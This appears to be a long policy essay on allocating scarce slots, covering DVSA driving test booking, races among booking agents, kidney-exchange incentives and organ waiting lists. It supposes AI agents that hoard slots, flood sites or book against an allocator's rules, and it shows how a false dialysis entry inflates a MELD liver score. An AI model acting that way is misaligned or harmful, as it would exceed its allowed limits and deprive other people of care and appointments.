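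Resale was possible because the booking system did not check that the person booking was the licence holder, and because it let instructors swap tests between pupils. Swapping was meant to let an instructor put forward whichever pupil was most ready, but some learners had more than 100 swaps in their names, at times without knowing it. The number of swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests.

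DVSA's attempts to block bots had limited success. Requests passing through its bot protection grew from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day in September 2025, and bot developers overcame one important new defence within a day. The heavy traffic made the site unstable at busy times, so people booking by hand had trouble using it.

The shortage changed how honest learners behaved too. Some booked before they had taken a lesson. Others booked wherever they found a slot and planned to move the test later, which kept local learners from taking those slots. Learners with tests booked at Inverness, in the north of Scotland, lived 133 kilometres away on average, though a few were probably students who lived in Inverness during term. As a result, DVSA could no longer tell how many people wanted a test or where, information it needed to decide where to send examiners.

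An AI agent acting for one learner would resemble a cancellation checker more than a reseller, since it has nothing to sell. Personal agents may therefore avoid the problem of resale, but they would still disadvantage people who search by hand and put load on the website.

### The new rules and their measured results

DVSA first tried to restrict businesses. Auto Express' *Driving test booking rules shake-up* (2026) explains that until January 2025 instructors could book tests for people they were not teaching. DVSA then tightened its terms, closed 880 business accounts between January and September for breaking them, and capped swaps at 30 per learner, then at 10. It also consulted the public about further restrictions. DVSA's *Improving car driving test booking rules* reports that the agency removed 8,803 automated responses from the consultation, leaving 93,421 to analyse.

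The stricter rules came into force in stages in 2026, as set out in DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a booking | Up to six | Two, including swaps | 31 March 2026 |
| Who may book and manage a test | The learner or an instructor | Only the learner | 12 May 2026 |
| Unofficial services that search for slots | Allowed | Banned | 12 May 2026 |
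| Where a learner may move a test | Any centre | The three nearest centres, or the one first booked | 9 June 2026 |

Booking a driving test for someone else is now against the law. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) explains that changing, swapping or cancelling someone else's test breaks the terms of the service. DVSA can respond to breaches by cancelling the booking or suspending online access for the learner, who then has to book by phone.

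DVSA has been slower to introduce identity checks. It announced in November 2025 that it would check bookings against licence records. But the day before the learner-only rule began, it told instructors in *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) that it was adding no further identity checks at that stage. By August it had introduced them for swaps. Anyone making a booking must confirm that they are the learner who will take the test, but a reseller who is willing to break the law may also be willing to confirm this falsely.

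DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) gives the results for the first four months.

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until at least 10% of slots are still open | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Median wait between booking and taking a test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |
| Share of appointments still open | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |

Slots became easier to find, but the typical learner who took a test had waited two weeks longer for it. DVSA had expected this because the rules closed off unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. The median wait has since fallen slightly, to 10.3 weeks for tests taken in October. *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis, 2026) reported that month that the availability measure had improved too.

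It is hard to say how much of this improvement the booking rules caused. DVSA had 157 more full-time equivalent examiners in July than a year earlier, and it carried out over 120,000 more tests between April and July than in the same months of 2025. The added capacity alone would have freed up slots. The agency credits the rules with only part of the improvement.

The figures also don't measure fairness, which was the main reason for the rules. A median doesn't show whether the learners who used to lose out are now doing better or worse. It would be more useful to know how many learners still pay a reseller, and how long people wait if they have neither money nor much free time.

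The ban has taken away an advantage that people could buy, but free time still helps a great deal. DVSA's *Driving test appointments* explains that earlier slots can appear at any moment, that most centres have no waiting list, and that the agency cannot notify anyone when a slot opens. It advises learners to keep checking, but not repeatedly within a short period, because the site may lock them out. According to DVSA's *Giving you a clearer picture of driving test waiting times* (2026), those who check regularly can often get a test much sooner. A student with free afternoons therefore has a better chance than a care worker who can't look at a phone during a shift.

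### A race for ten slots

Suppose a clinic has ten appointments, and 100 people with equal need each want one. If they all search by hand and are equally quick, each has a 10% chance of getting one. Now suppose some of them get agents that can take a slot before any human can click on it.

| People with fast agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 9.1% |
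| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% |
| 95 | 10.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

Suppose 100 people are competing for ten appointments. The first person to get a booking agent goes from a 10% chance to a guaranteed appointment and hardly hurts anyone, because the other 99 still share nine appointments. Once 20 people have agents, their chance is 50% and everyone else's is zero. When all 100 have agents, each person's chance is back to 10%, but 100 agents are now checking the calendar day and night.

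People would still buy booking agents even if they knew that their odds would be no better once everyone had one. Suppose 100 people want ten appointments, and a slot is worth £200 to each of them. If the other 99 have agents, the last person has no chance without one and a one-in-ten chance with one. That chance is worth £20, so an agent is worth buying at any lower price. If agents cost £15 each, the group spends £1,500 to share out slots worth £2,000 in total, and everyone has the same odds as when searching was free.

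The competition also burdens the clinic. If each of the 100 agents checks the calendar once a second, its website receives 8.64 million requests a day about ten appointments.

The row with 95 agents may be the most worrying in the long run. When nearly everyone has an agent, having one improves a person's odds by only half a percentage point compared with a world without agents. The five people without one are shut out completely, which an allocator looking only at average results would hardly notice. They are likely to be very old, very ill, poor or uncomfortable with computers.

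Giving everyone an agent would not equalize the odds if some agents were faster. If 20 of the 100 people paid for a faster version, the odds would go back to 50% for them and zero for the rest. Differences in speed are easier to deal with than differences in negotiating skill, because an allocator can choose a rule under which speed doesn't matter.

Covid vaccines led to a similar race for appointments in early 2021. Huge Ma, a software developer in New York, built a free bot called TurboVax, which scanned vaccination websites and posted open appointments on Twitter. People still had to book the appointments themselves. Because the posts were public, the bot saved effort for everyone who followed it, whereas a private agent helps only its principal. But it still favoured people who were online when a post appeared, which put many of those most at risk from the virus at a disadvantage.

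### What the remedies cost people who need help

Identity checks stop one person from collecting several slots under different names. They also make resale harder, since each slot belongs to a named person. But they don't stop the race to book first, because the 20 people with fast agents in the example are all real and want only one slot each.

Rules that let only the learner book a driving test can be a serious obstacle for somebody who relies on others to book. DVSA's *Driving test booking service consultation* (2025) discusses linking bookings to the government's single sign-on system, whose data protection rules allow only the licence holder to see the booking. A friend, relative or support worker may now help a learner to book only if the learner is with them at the time. In August, three months after the learner-only rule took effect, DVSA said it planned to work with charities on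 a way for learners who need support to appoint someone to deal with the agency for them.

A better rule would check who the slot is for and let an authorised helper or agent book it. The allocator could then limit each verified person to one slot, whoever books it. Zocdoc's combination of registration and consent is a step towards this. Resellers might pose as helpers, so the allocator would probably need to cap how many people one helper can act for, with exceptions for places such as care homes. All this takes staff and money, which may be why DVSA began with a simple ban.

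Limits on holds and changes work well against hoarding. DVSA allows one driving test booking per licence at a time, and it gives a learner 15 minutes to complete a booking after choosing a slot. Learners can move a test only to a nearby centre, which should discourage people in London from booking in Inverness and moving the test later. A clinic could similarly limit each patient to one upcoming appointment with each kind of specialist.

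These limits are hardest on people whose lives are unpredictable. A learner with a chronic illness may use both changes in a month, and must then cancel and book again if they need another. Fifteen minutes may be too short for someone who has to ring a carer to check whether they can get a lift. An allocator can reduce the harm by not counting changes made for medical reasons, though it then has to decide what proof to ask for. DVSA already restores both changes when it moves a test itself, for example because of bad weather.

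A lottery removes the advantage of speed. The clinic could take requests all week and draw ten names on Friday, so that each of the 100 people would have a 10% chance whether they applied on Monday morning or Thursday night. A lottery also suits people who need help applying, since a relative can enter them during a weekend visit. Washington, D.C. similarly replaced its race for vaccine appointments in March 2021 with pre-registration, then drew names partly at random.

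Lotteries can make resale harder too. A reseller must be able to pass a slot to the buyer, either by a swap or by cancelling it and instantly rebooking it in the buyer's name. If the clinic bans swaps and puts every cancelled slot into the next draw, the reseller can't transfer the slot. The clinic still needs to check identities to stop people from entering the same draw repeatedly.

The main difficulty with a lottery is late cancellations. If a patient cancels a Wednesday morning appointment on Tuesday, the clinic can't wait until Friday to fill it. It could draw from a list of people willing to come at short notice, but the winner has to see the message quickly, which again favours people with agents or with someone to watch their phone. A lottery winner may also draw a time they can't make. The clinic can make this less likely by drawing an order and letting people choose in turn, or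 by asking people to rank the available times in advance.

An ordinary queue also removes most of the advantage of speed, since people need to be quick only once, when they join. A reader commenting on DVSA's August post suggested a queue for learners, and the agency replied that this would be a significant change that would need careful consideration. It already does something similar at some centres that don't open every day, where a learner can put a test on hold and DVSA tries to find a date. A queue demands little of people who need help, provided they hear about it as early as everyone else.

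None of these remedies accounts for how much each person needs the slot. Suppose ten of the 100 people are urgent cases. A lottery would give a slot to one of them on average. The race between 20 fast agents would also serve one on average if urgent patients were as likely as others to have an agent, but none if they had no agents. Ranking by need would serve all ten.

For medical appointments, that gain is large enough to justify considerable trouble. The clinic has to check claims of urgency, but proof such as a doctor's letter is hardest to get for patients who already have trouble seeing a doctor. Patients who struggle to book may also struggle to describe their symptoms. The clinic could have a nurse or its own phone agent ask every patient the same questions, so that less depends on how well a patient's agent writes.

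Ranking by need is less attractive for driving tests. According to the National Audit Office, around 30% of learners in a DVSA survey needed to drive for their job. That is a good reason to want an early test, but learners could easily claim it, and checking their claims would be a lot of work with nearly two million tests a year. A lottery or queue, with a small number of tests set aside for cases that an employer or hospital can confirm, would probably be fairer in practice.

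An allocator could also charge more. Resellers can make money because some learners will pay far more than £62, and a high enough official price would put resellers out of business. It would also give the tests to whoever could afford them. Raising the fee to £86, DVSA's cost of providing a test, would be easier to defend if the money paid for more examiners. More tests would help everyone, including people without agents, but booking rules can't provide them. DVSA's *New driving test booking service* (2026) acknowledges that the agency's planned booking platform can't either.

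### What an agent should do when speed is the only rule

Many allocators will keep serving whoever asks first, because this is cheap to run and easy to explain. Where they do this and allow agents, Ana's agent may ask for a slot as soon as one appears. If it held back, the slot would only go to the next fastest agent, whose patient might be less ill than Ana.

The agent should ask for only one slot, though. Booking three may be legal and within the clinic's rules, but it takes two appointments away from other patients while Ana decides. The benefit to her is small compared with that.

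It is harder to decide how often the agent should check the calendar. If Ana's agent checks every ten minutes and Ben's checks every second, Ben will nearly always get the appointment. Ana would be right to feel badly served, and her agent's restraint would not help anyone who needs the appointment more than Ben does. The better argument for restraint is that heavy traffic harms everyone, as it did when people could not get into DVSA's website. An agent should therefore keep to any limit the allocator publishes. If there is none, it should check no more often than the site can easily handle, and stop if the site slows down.

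Companies that run agents could do more than any single agent can. If a provider had all its agents check every ten minutes, at randomly chosen times, its users would have equal odds against each other. The 100 agents in the example would make 14,400 requests a day instead of 8.64 million. But a rival provider could win customers by checking faster, so such a limit will probably last only if the allocator sets it for everyone.

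The agent can also help Ana in ways that don't depend on speed, such as looking for less popular hours and other clinics. If she is losing her vision, it should help her phone the clinic and ask whether urgent patients can get an appointment another way, since an online calendar may have no place to say that her case is urgent. A clinic whose policy is first come, first served may still make room for an emergency.

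When Ana no longer needs an appointment, her agent should promptly ask her whether it can cancel. She loses nothing by cancelling, and this may be the most useful thing agents could do for other people. DVSA lost 52,054 tests in 2024–25 because learners did not turn up. The earlier someone cancels, the more likely another learner is to take the slot.

An agent should not book an appointment if the allocator forbids it to, even if the allocator is unlikely to notice. The driving test booking service requires confirmation that the person booking is the learner who will take the test. An agent can't truthfully confirm this, though British law may leave some doubt about whether software on a learner's own laptop counts as somebody else making the booking. The ban on unofficial services that scan for slots also suggests that the agent shouldn't book. The agent can still explain how the system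 works. For example, the tests released at six on Monday mornings are all 24 weeks away, so a learner who wants an earlier one has no reason to join the queue then. If a disability makes it impossible for the learner to book alone, the agent should help them find a person who can sit with them or help them reach DVSA by phone. It should also help them tell DVSA that its rule prevents them from booking.

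## Kidney exchange: hospitals acting for their own patients

A kidney exchange has no kidneys of its own, unlike a clinic, which has its appointments whether or not Ana's agent cooperates with the booking desk. The exchange can only reallocate the kidneys that patients' relatives and friends offer, so whoever represents a patient with a willing donor can make other patients worse off just by keeping that pair out. In the exchanges that economists have studied, these representatives are hospitals, or in practice the doctors who run their transplant programs, not AI agents.

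A healthy person can live with one kidney, but many patients have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. Their blood types may be incompatible. For example, a patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, though type O donors can give to patients of any blood type. The patient may also have antibodies against the donor's tissue, and doctors call patients with antibodies against most donors highly sensitised. A patient and a willing donor who don't match are called an incompatible pair, and two such pairs can swap donors if each donor matches the other pair's patient. The first American swap took place at Rhode Island Hospital in 2000. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Organ Allocation and Transplantation*, count 1,428 exchange transplants in the United States in 2025, out of about 6,500 from living donors.

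Exchange programs look for swaps in a compatibility graph. Each patient-donor pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, or cycle, is a possible exchange. Surgeons normally do all the operations in a cycle at once, because a donor whose relative already has a kidney might back out. A three-way cycle therefore needs six operating rooms and six surgical teams, and programs rarely attempt longer ones.

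A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger. That patient's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. The operations can be months apart, because a pair still has its own donor if the chain breaks before reaching it. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) studied records ending in 2014, in which chains had grown to about 90% of transplants at the National Kidney Registry, the largest US exchange.

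A pair can take part only once, so a program has to choose among overlapping cycles and chains. It usually picks the combination with the most transplants, often with extra weight for children or highly sensitised patients. A computer can find the largest combination quickly if only two-way swaps are allowed. Allowing three-way cycles makes the problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large pool, but real pools have few enough arrows for software to solve it. In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues first solve the problem without a limit on cycle length, then forbid any overlong cycle in the answer and solve it again.

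### Why a single pair has no reason to hide anything

In 2004, the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a large-scale exchange with cycles and chains. Surgeons could manage only two-way swaps at the time, so the three published a design for those in 2005. They paid close attention to whether patients and their surgeons would report honestly.

Their priority mechanism considers patients in a fixed order and keeps each one who can be included in a set of swaps with everyone kept so far. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) describes a mechanism of this kind as strategyproof. A patient who reports honestly and gets nothing can't get a kidney by refusing some that she could accept, or by hiding a second willing donor. Doing either only removes possible swaps, and the set that left her out is still available, so the program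 picks it again. A patient who gets a kidney by reporting honestly has nothing more to gain, provided that all compatible kidneys are equally good for her.

She also can't easily make up a match between a donor and a patient, because a laboratory tests for compatibility. According to Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, standard blood tests have since removed much of the choice about what to report.

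The argument works because a single patient either gets a kidney or doesn't. A hospital with several patients may have one who is included in the chosen swaps and another who isn't, and it may do better by withdrawing the first from the exchange.

### When a hospital decides for several patients

Suppose hospital A has two pairs, a1 and a2, that can swap with each other, and hospital B has two pairs, b1 and b2, that cannot. The only other possible exchange is a three-way cycle in which a1's donor gives to b1's patient, b1's donor to b2's patient, and b2's donor to a1's patient. Because a1 can take part in only one exchange, a program that maximizes transplants will choose the cycle over the swap.

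| What hospital A does | A's patients with kidneys | B's patients with kidneys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters both pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeps both and swaps them itself | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The patient in a1 gets a kidney whether or not hospital A takes part. The conflict is between the patient in a2, who gets one only if A stays out, and hospital B's two patients, who get theirs only if A takes part.

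An allocation is individually rational if no participant would have done better by staying out. Ashlagi and Roth apply this to hospitals by counting patients, so the program must find kidneys for at least as many of A's patients as A could have helped on its own. In the example, only A's internal swap meets that condition, so the program can't arrange three transplants and still respect individual rationality.

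The loss can be larger. Suppose a hospital has three pairs that could form a cycle among themselves, but two of them could instead each complete a separate three-way cycle with other hospitals' pairs. The program could arrange six transplants, but only three if it has to leave that hospital no worse off. Ashlagi and Roth prove that half is the largest possible loss when cycles have at most three pairs.

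This conflict does not arise if a program uses only two-way swaps. The program can start with the patients each hospital could match itself and expand that group to the maximum without dropping anyone, although some patients will change partners. But Roth, Sönmez and Ünver showed in notes from 2007 that hospitals may still gain by hiding pairs from the program.

An example with seven patient-donor pairs shows how a hospital can help its own patients by withholding pairs from a shared exchange program. The pairs are in a row, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Hospital A has the first, fourth, fifth and sixth pairs, and hospital B has the rest. At most six patients can get kidneys. If the program would leave out one of A's patients, A can withhold the fifth and sixth pairs and swap them itself. The program then has to match the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth,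 so all of A's patients get kidneys and one of B's doesn't. If the program would leave out one of B's patients, B can do the same with the second and third pairs. When only one hospital does this, six patients still get kidneys, but the patient left out is the other hospital's. If both do it, only four patients get kidneys.

Ashlagi and Roth also show that no strategyproof and individually rational mechanism can guarantee more than half of the possible transplants in every pool. If the mechanism can use random draws, the limit is seven-eighths.

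Hospitals do behave this way. Michael Rees, a surgeon who directs the Alliance for Paired Donation, another large US exchange, told Ashlagi and Roth that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem". *Mix and Match* (2010) cites reports from the same exchange that hospitals were abandoning the swaps it assigned them and doing internal ones instead.

### A guarantee costs little in a large pool

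Blood types explain why a larger exchange helps. A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor is easy to match, because a type O kidney is compatible with nearly anyone's blood type. A pair with a type O patient and a type A donor is hard to match, because the patient needs a type O kidney, which is scarcer than the type A kidney the pair offers. Easy pairs are rare in an exchange, since most type O donors can give directly to their own relative. If a hospital swaps two easy pairs with each other, two patients get kidneys, but four would get them if each easy pair swapped with a hard pair instead.

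In a large pool, many hard-to-match pairs go without a kidney whatever the program does. The program can therefore choose which of these pairs to help so that each hospital gets as many transplants as it could have arranged alone, with little effect on the total. Ashlagi and Roth simulated this guarantee with about ten pairs per hospital. It reduced the average total from 52.44 transplants to 51.72 with ten hospitals, and from 88.81 to 88.08 with sixteen. They also prove that the loss is about 1% in almost every very large pool.

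In the simulation, the guarantee reduced the total by less than one transplant, a small loss compared with the loss when hospitals hold pairs back. When all sixteen hospitals first arranged whatever exchanges they could among their own pairs, the total fell to 76.89 transplants. A program that offered the guarantee could therefore gain about eleven transplants if it persuaded hospitals to enter all their pairs.

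The proof assumes that the number of hospitals grows while each stays small enough that, on average, it can match fewer of its hard pairs internally than it has easy pairs of the reverse blood types. In simulations, hospitals met this condition up to a size of at least 70 pairs. No hospital had entered more than ten pairs in a month in either of the two large exchanges that Ashlagi and Roth examined. The proof also assumes that blood types are about as common as they are in the United States and that the average patient can accept tissue from more than half of donors. The model has one round of matching and no chains.

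Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that real pools contain many highly sensitised patients and therefore allow far fewer swaps, partly because hospitals match their easy pairs internally.

### The bonus mechanism

Even with a guarantee, a hospital may gain by holding back an easy pair. Suppose hospital A has one easy pair and two hard ones, and the easy pair can swap with either. The other hospitals have two easy pairs and four hard ones in total. Each easy pair in the program lets one hard pair get a kidney, and a lottery decides which hard pair.

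If A withholds its easy pair, the program draws two of the six hard pairs. A then swaps its easy pair with one of its own hard pairs that was not drawn, if there is one. The program has a 16 in 30 chance of drawing exactly one of A's hard pairs, in which case all three of A's patients get kidneys. Otherwise two do, so on average 2.53 of A's patients get kidneys.

If A enters the easy pair, the program has three places for hard pairs, and A's average depends on how it fills them.

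| How the program fills the three places | A's average if it enters its easy pair | A's average if it holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery among all six hard pairs | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| One place guaranteed to A, equal lottery among the other five pairs | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| One place guaranteed to A, which also keeps two lottery tickets | 2.60 | 2.53 |

The last row shows the idea behind Ashlagi and Roth's bonus mechanism, which they compare to frequent flyer programs. A hospital's guaranteed place does not use up a ticket, so hospital A has two tickets for its one remaining hard pair. The extra ticket is its reward for entering the easy pair.

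The full mechanism first takes pairs whose patient and donor have the same blood type and matches them with others like them. It then matches pairs that need B and offer A with pairs that need A and offer B. It runs a separate lottery for each kind of hard pair. It also splits the hospitals into two groups and matches the easy pairs of one group with the hard pairs of the other, which makes the proof easier.

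Ashlagi and Roth prove that if all other hospitals enter all their pairs, a hospital can expect to gain almost nothing by hiding some of its own, and that the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the number of hospitals grows. The proof assumes that the hospital knows the general odds but not which pairs the others have. This result is weaker than strategyproofness, which would have to hold whatever the other hospitals did. The proof also needs a stricter limit on hospital size. In simulations, hospitals with up to at least 30 pairs met this limit. Hospitals in the simulations never gained by hiding pairs, including some that were probably too large for the proof to cover.

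Chains raise a similar problem, since a hospital with an altruistic donor can start one without the program. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) presents a mechanism for chains under which hiding pairs can't help a hospital. Its first version could still leave the hospital with the altruistic donor worse off than if it had run its own chain. A second version prevents this by using, when necessary, the longest chain that the hospital could have run alone.

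### How many transplants fragmentation costs

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the loss in the United States. They compared records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with the records of the three largest exchanges. Because all the records were anonymous, they matched them by details such as blood type, tissue type, hospital and date. They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, without any of the three exchanges.

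Hospitals used scarce kidneys less well in their internal swaps than the exchanges did. In the hospitals' swaps, 22.8% of type O donors gave to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry. About half of these transplants at the registry went to highly sensitised patients, who may have had no other option, but almost none of the hospitals' did.

The researchers then built a day-by-day simulation of the registry. Pairs and altruistic donors arrive at the rate recorded from April 2012 to December 2014, software proposes exchanges, some proposals fall through, and some patients leave without a kidney. The registry's data did not include how often proposals fell through, so the researchers chose the failure rates that best reproduced its actual results. They then varied the number of arrivals to see how a registry's success depends on its size.

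| Exchange | Donors per year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital larger than 90% of others | 27 | 0.29 |
| Largest single-hospital program | 109 | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | about 530 | 0.51 |

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how many donors each hospital would have needed to produce its internal transplants, and how many more transplants those donors would have yielded at the registry's rate. Across all hospitals, the loss was about 500 transplants a year, when all kidney exchanges together were producing around 800.

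The estimate assumes that a hospital's own pairs resemble those at the registry and that the hospital matches them in isolation. With other mixes of pairs, the total ranged from 432 to 645. Many hospitals also sent some pairs to the registry, so their internal swaps may have been less wasteful than the calculation implies. The 96 hospitals that never used the registry account for about 244 lost transplants, and the researchers treat 240 as a cautious estimate for the whole market. Exchange has grown considerably since 2014, so these figures do not measure the present loss.

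Part of the problem was how the registry rewarded hospitals. An easy pair without high sensitisation added an average of 1.34 transplants to the registry's total, but its own patient had only an 80% chance of getting a kidney. A hard pair, also without high sensitisation, added just 0.05, and its patient had a 36% chance. A hospital with two easy pairs could therefore get two transplants by swapping them internally, but an average of only 1.6 by entering them in the registry, which could have used them to produce almost three.

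Loyalty to patients can't explain everything, however. Small hospitals were the least likely to join the registry, although they had the least chance of finding swaps among their own patients. Joining cost them about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and it required extra tests and scheduling. Agarwal and colleagues cite one estimate that a transplant is worth over $1 million to society, but it brings the hospital only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue, most of which goes on costs. They estimate that better rewards alone would recover roughly 55 to 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond. That is at most half of even their cautious estimate of the transplants lost, so much of the loss probably came from hospitals sparing themselves expense and work.

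### Rewards and mandates

Agarwal and colleagues propose that an exchange keep a points account for each hospital. When a pair gets a transplant, its hospital would earn points according to how much pairs of that kind add to the exchange, and lose one point for the kidney its patient received. On the figures above, the hospital would gain about 0.7 points overall for an easy pair and lose about 0.9 for a hard one. The exchange would not arrange any transplant that took a hospital's balance below a set limit. The researchers think this suits real exchanges better than the bonus mechanism, which doesn't allow for pairs arriving over time.

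US exchanges have used simpler rewards. For years, when a hospital supplied an altruistic donor, they usually found a kidney for one of its unpaired patients in return. The national pilot program gave priority points to swaps within one hospital. Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues (2013) reported that such a swap earned 75 points, compared with 125 for a highly sensitised patient, and that the program was considering an increase to attract easy-to-match pairs. Extra points make a hospital more likely to get its own swap but don't guarantee it. They can also make the program choose an internal swap when another use of the pairs would have helped more people. UNOS, which runs the program, has since changed the points to help hard-to-match pairs, according to its notice *KPD system priority points updated*.

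The National Kidney Registry has moved closer to a points account. Its *Quarterly Report* (2021) lists a balance for each hospital, called its "Center Liquidity Contribution". In January 2021 the balances ranged from 15,880 at the University of Minnesota to −14,830 at Mount Sinai. The registry attributes 100 match offers and 38 transplants at Georgetown in 2020 to these balances. It doesn't give the formula, so it is hard to tell whether hospitals earn credit in proportion to what their pairs add.

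The National Kidney Registry also tries to attract patients who don't need a swap because they already have a compatible donor. Its *Kidney Matching Tips* advises hospitals that these patients can usually find a closer tissue match through the registry within three months. This makes joining worthwhile for the patient as well as the hospital, and brings in donors who can help others.

The National Kidney Registry (2024) expected to arrange about 1,700 transplants in 2024, up from 1,439 in 2023. Those totals include other kinds of living donation besides kidney exchange, and the growth may have little to do with how the registry rewards hospitals.

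A government could instead require hospitals to take part, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this can backfire if a hospital would rather do no exchanges than pay to join. Suppose the registry can find kidneys for half of a hospital's patients, the hospital can find them for 30% by itself, and it values each transplant at $50,000. The hospital will join voluntarily if entering a pair costs less than $10,000. If the government bans internal swaps, the hospital will join at any cost up to $25,000. Above that, it will stop doing exchanges, and even the 30% it could have matched itself will miss out on those transplants. Ashlagi and Roth point out that a hospital could also get around the requirement by entering all its pairs but setting their maximum travel distance to zero, so that only internal swaps would qualify.

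Countries also hold pairs back from each other. In their 2026 survey, Ashlagi and Roth describe a joint exchange between Spain, Italy and Portugal, which have about 118 million people between them. It accounts for less than 5% of the transplants arranged by four cross-border programs, although the other three serve far fewer people. Only three Portuguese patients had received kidneys through it by the time of a 2024 study. Each country first matches as many pairs as it can at home and sends only the rest, which are rarely compatible with each other. The Nordic countries also send some easy-to-match pairs, and have had more success.

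### When a loyal hospital may stay out

When Ana's agent defers to the clinic, Ana may lose the appointment to Ben, but she didn't have one yet. The patient in a2, however, already has a swap available within hospital A. If A enters both pairs, it gives up the kidney that patient would have received so that two strangers can each get one. Three transplants are better than two, and B's patients matter as much as A's. But a2's patient came to A for treatment, and a2's donor agreed to an operation for that patient's sake. A doctor who gave up the swap without asking them would break a trust that living donation depends on.

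So A may reasonably refuse to enter the pairs. In a large pool, the program can remove the reason for refusing with a loss of about 1% of transplants, and only the program can do this for every hospital. It should change its rule before it blames hospitals for being loyal. In a pool of four pairs, the guarantee would reduce the number of transplants from three to two. In that case, A could ask a2's patient and donor whether they would wait, perhaps in return for priority in a later round, and accept a refusal.

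A guarantee that protects a hospital may not protect each of its patients. A points account credits hospital A for entering a1 and a2, but A may use the points for someone else next year, which doesn't help a2's patient. A guarantee based on the number of patients matched has the same weakness, since the program could match two of A's patients but leave out one whom A would have helped. Ashlagi and Roth consider a stricter guarantee that covers every patient the hospital could have matched by itself, and their results for large pools still hold. This version better suits a representative who has a duty to each patient.

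A's refusal is also justified only while a patient would lose out if A joined. A hospital that stays out to save fees and paperwork can't defend this as loyalty to its patients, who would have good reason to object.

It also matters whether the hospital is open about what it is doing. Hospital A breaks no rule by withholding a1 and a2 if the program lets members choose which pairs to enter. But if members must enter every pair, a hospital that joins and secretly withholds its easy-to-match pairs is manipulating the program. Its honest choices are to enter them all or leave. Once A has accepted a three-way cycle, it should also complete the swap, because B's patients may have passed up others while they waited.

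A personal AI agent would act for one patient, who would have nothing to gain from hiding information under the priority mechanism. But the agents for a1 and a2 could find each other and propose a swap outside the program, which would have the same effect as A's withholding. Agents might well find more such swaps than hospitals do, since some hospitals still match pairs by hand, but they would still need a hospital's surgeons to agree.

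AI agents that exchange less vital things, such as appointment times, may have no hospital to stop them. A company that runs agents for thousands of people could match its own users with each other first and send only the leftovers to a shared exchange, much as Spain, Italy and Portugal do with kidneys. Its users would be right to want this if the shared exchange might leave them worse off. To attract their easy trades, the shared exchange would have to guarantee each user a time at least as good as the company could have found without it.

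## Organ waiting lists: when representatives supply the facts that set priority

Patients without a willing living donor must wait for an organ from someone who has died. Their hospitals can't withhold these organs the way some withheld patient-donor pairs from kidney exchanges, but each hospital supplies most of the facts that determine its own patients' priority. The representatives are again doctors and hospitals, though an AI agent with access to a patient's medical record would face many of the same choices.

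### How the list works

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). When an organ becomes available, a local nonprofit called an organ procurement organization enters its details into a national computer system, which ranks the patients who might be compatible. Patients generally rank higher if they are sicker, have waited longer or are nearer, but the details differ by organ. For livers, the system uses a priority score, a number computed from medical or other data that sets a patient's place in line.

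The organization is supposed to offer the organ to the first patient's doctor. Doctors often refuse, for example because of the donor's age or the organ's size, and the offer then moves to the next patient. This process happens about 200 times a day, with a new list each time, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), which reprints a New York Times investigation.

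A patient's hospital decides whether to list the patient, reports the data used to rank them, and accepts or declines each organ offered. A doctor can favour a patient at any of these points, and the people who lose out are mostly strangers at other hospitals.

### One false entry in a liver score

Many countries rank liver patients by MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within three months. It uses three blood values. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The original formula, with bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and "ln" for the natural logarithm, is:

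MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Suppose a patient called Maya has a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0. Her hospital then falsely reports that she is on dialysis.

| Part of the score | True report | False report of dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin, 3.0 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR, 1.5 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Creatinine, 1.0 or 4.0 | 0 | 13.27 |
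| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| MELD | 15.1 | 28.4 |

Dialysis washes creatinine out of the blood, which makes failing kidneys look healthy. According to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*, the formula corrects for this by counting creatinine as 4.0 if the patient had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week, or 24 hours of continuous dialysis. A dishonest doctor can therefore raise a patient's score by falsely reporting dialysis, without altering any laboratory results.

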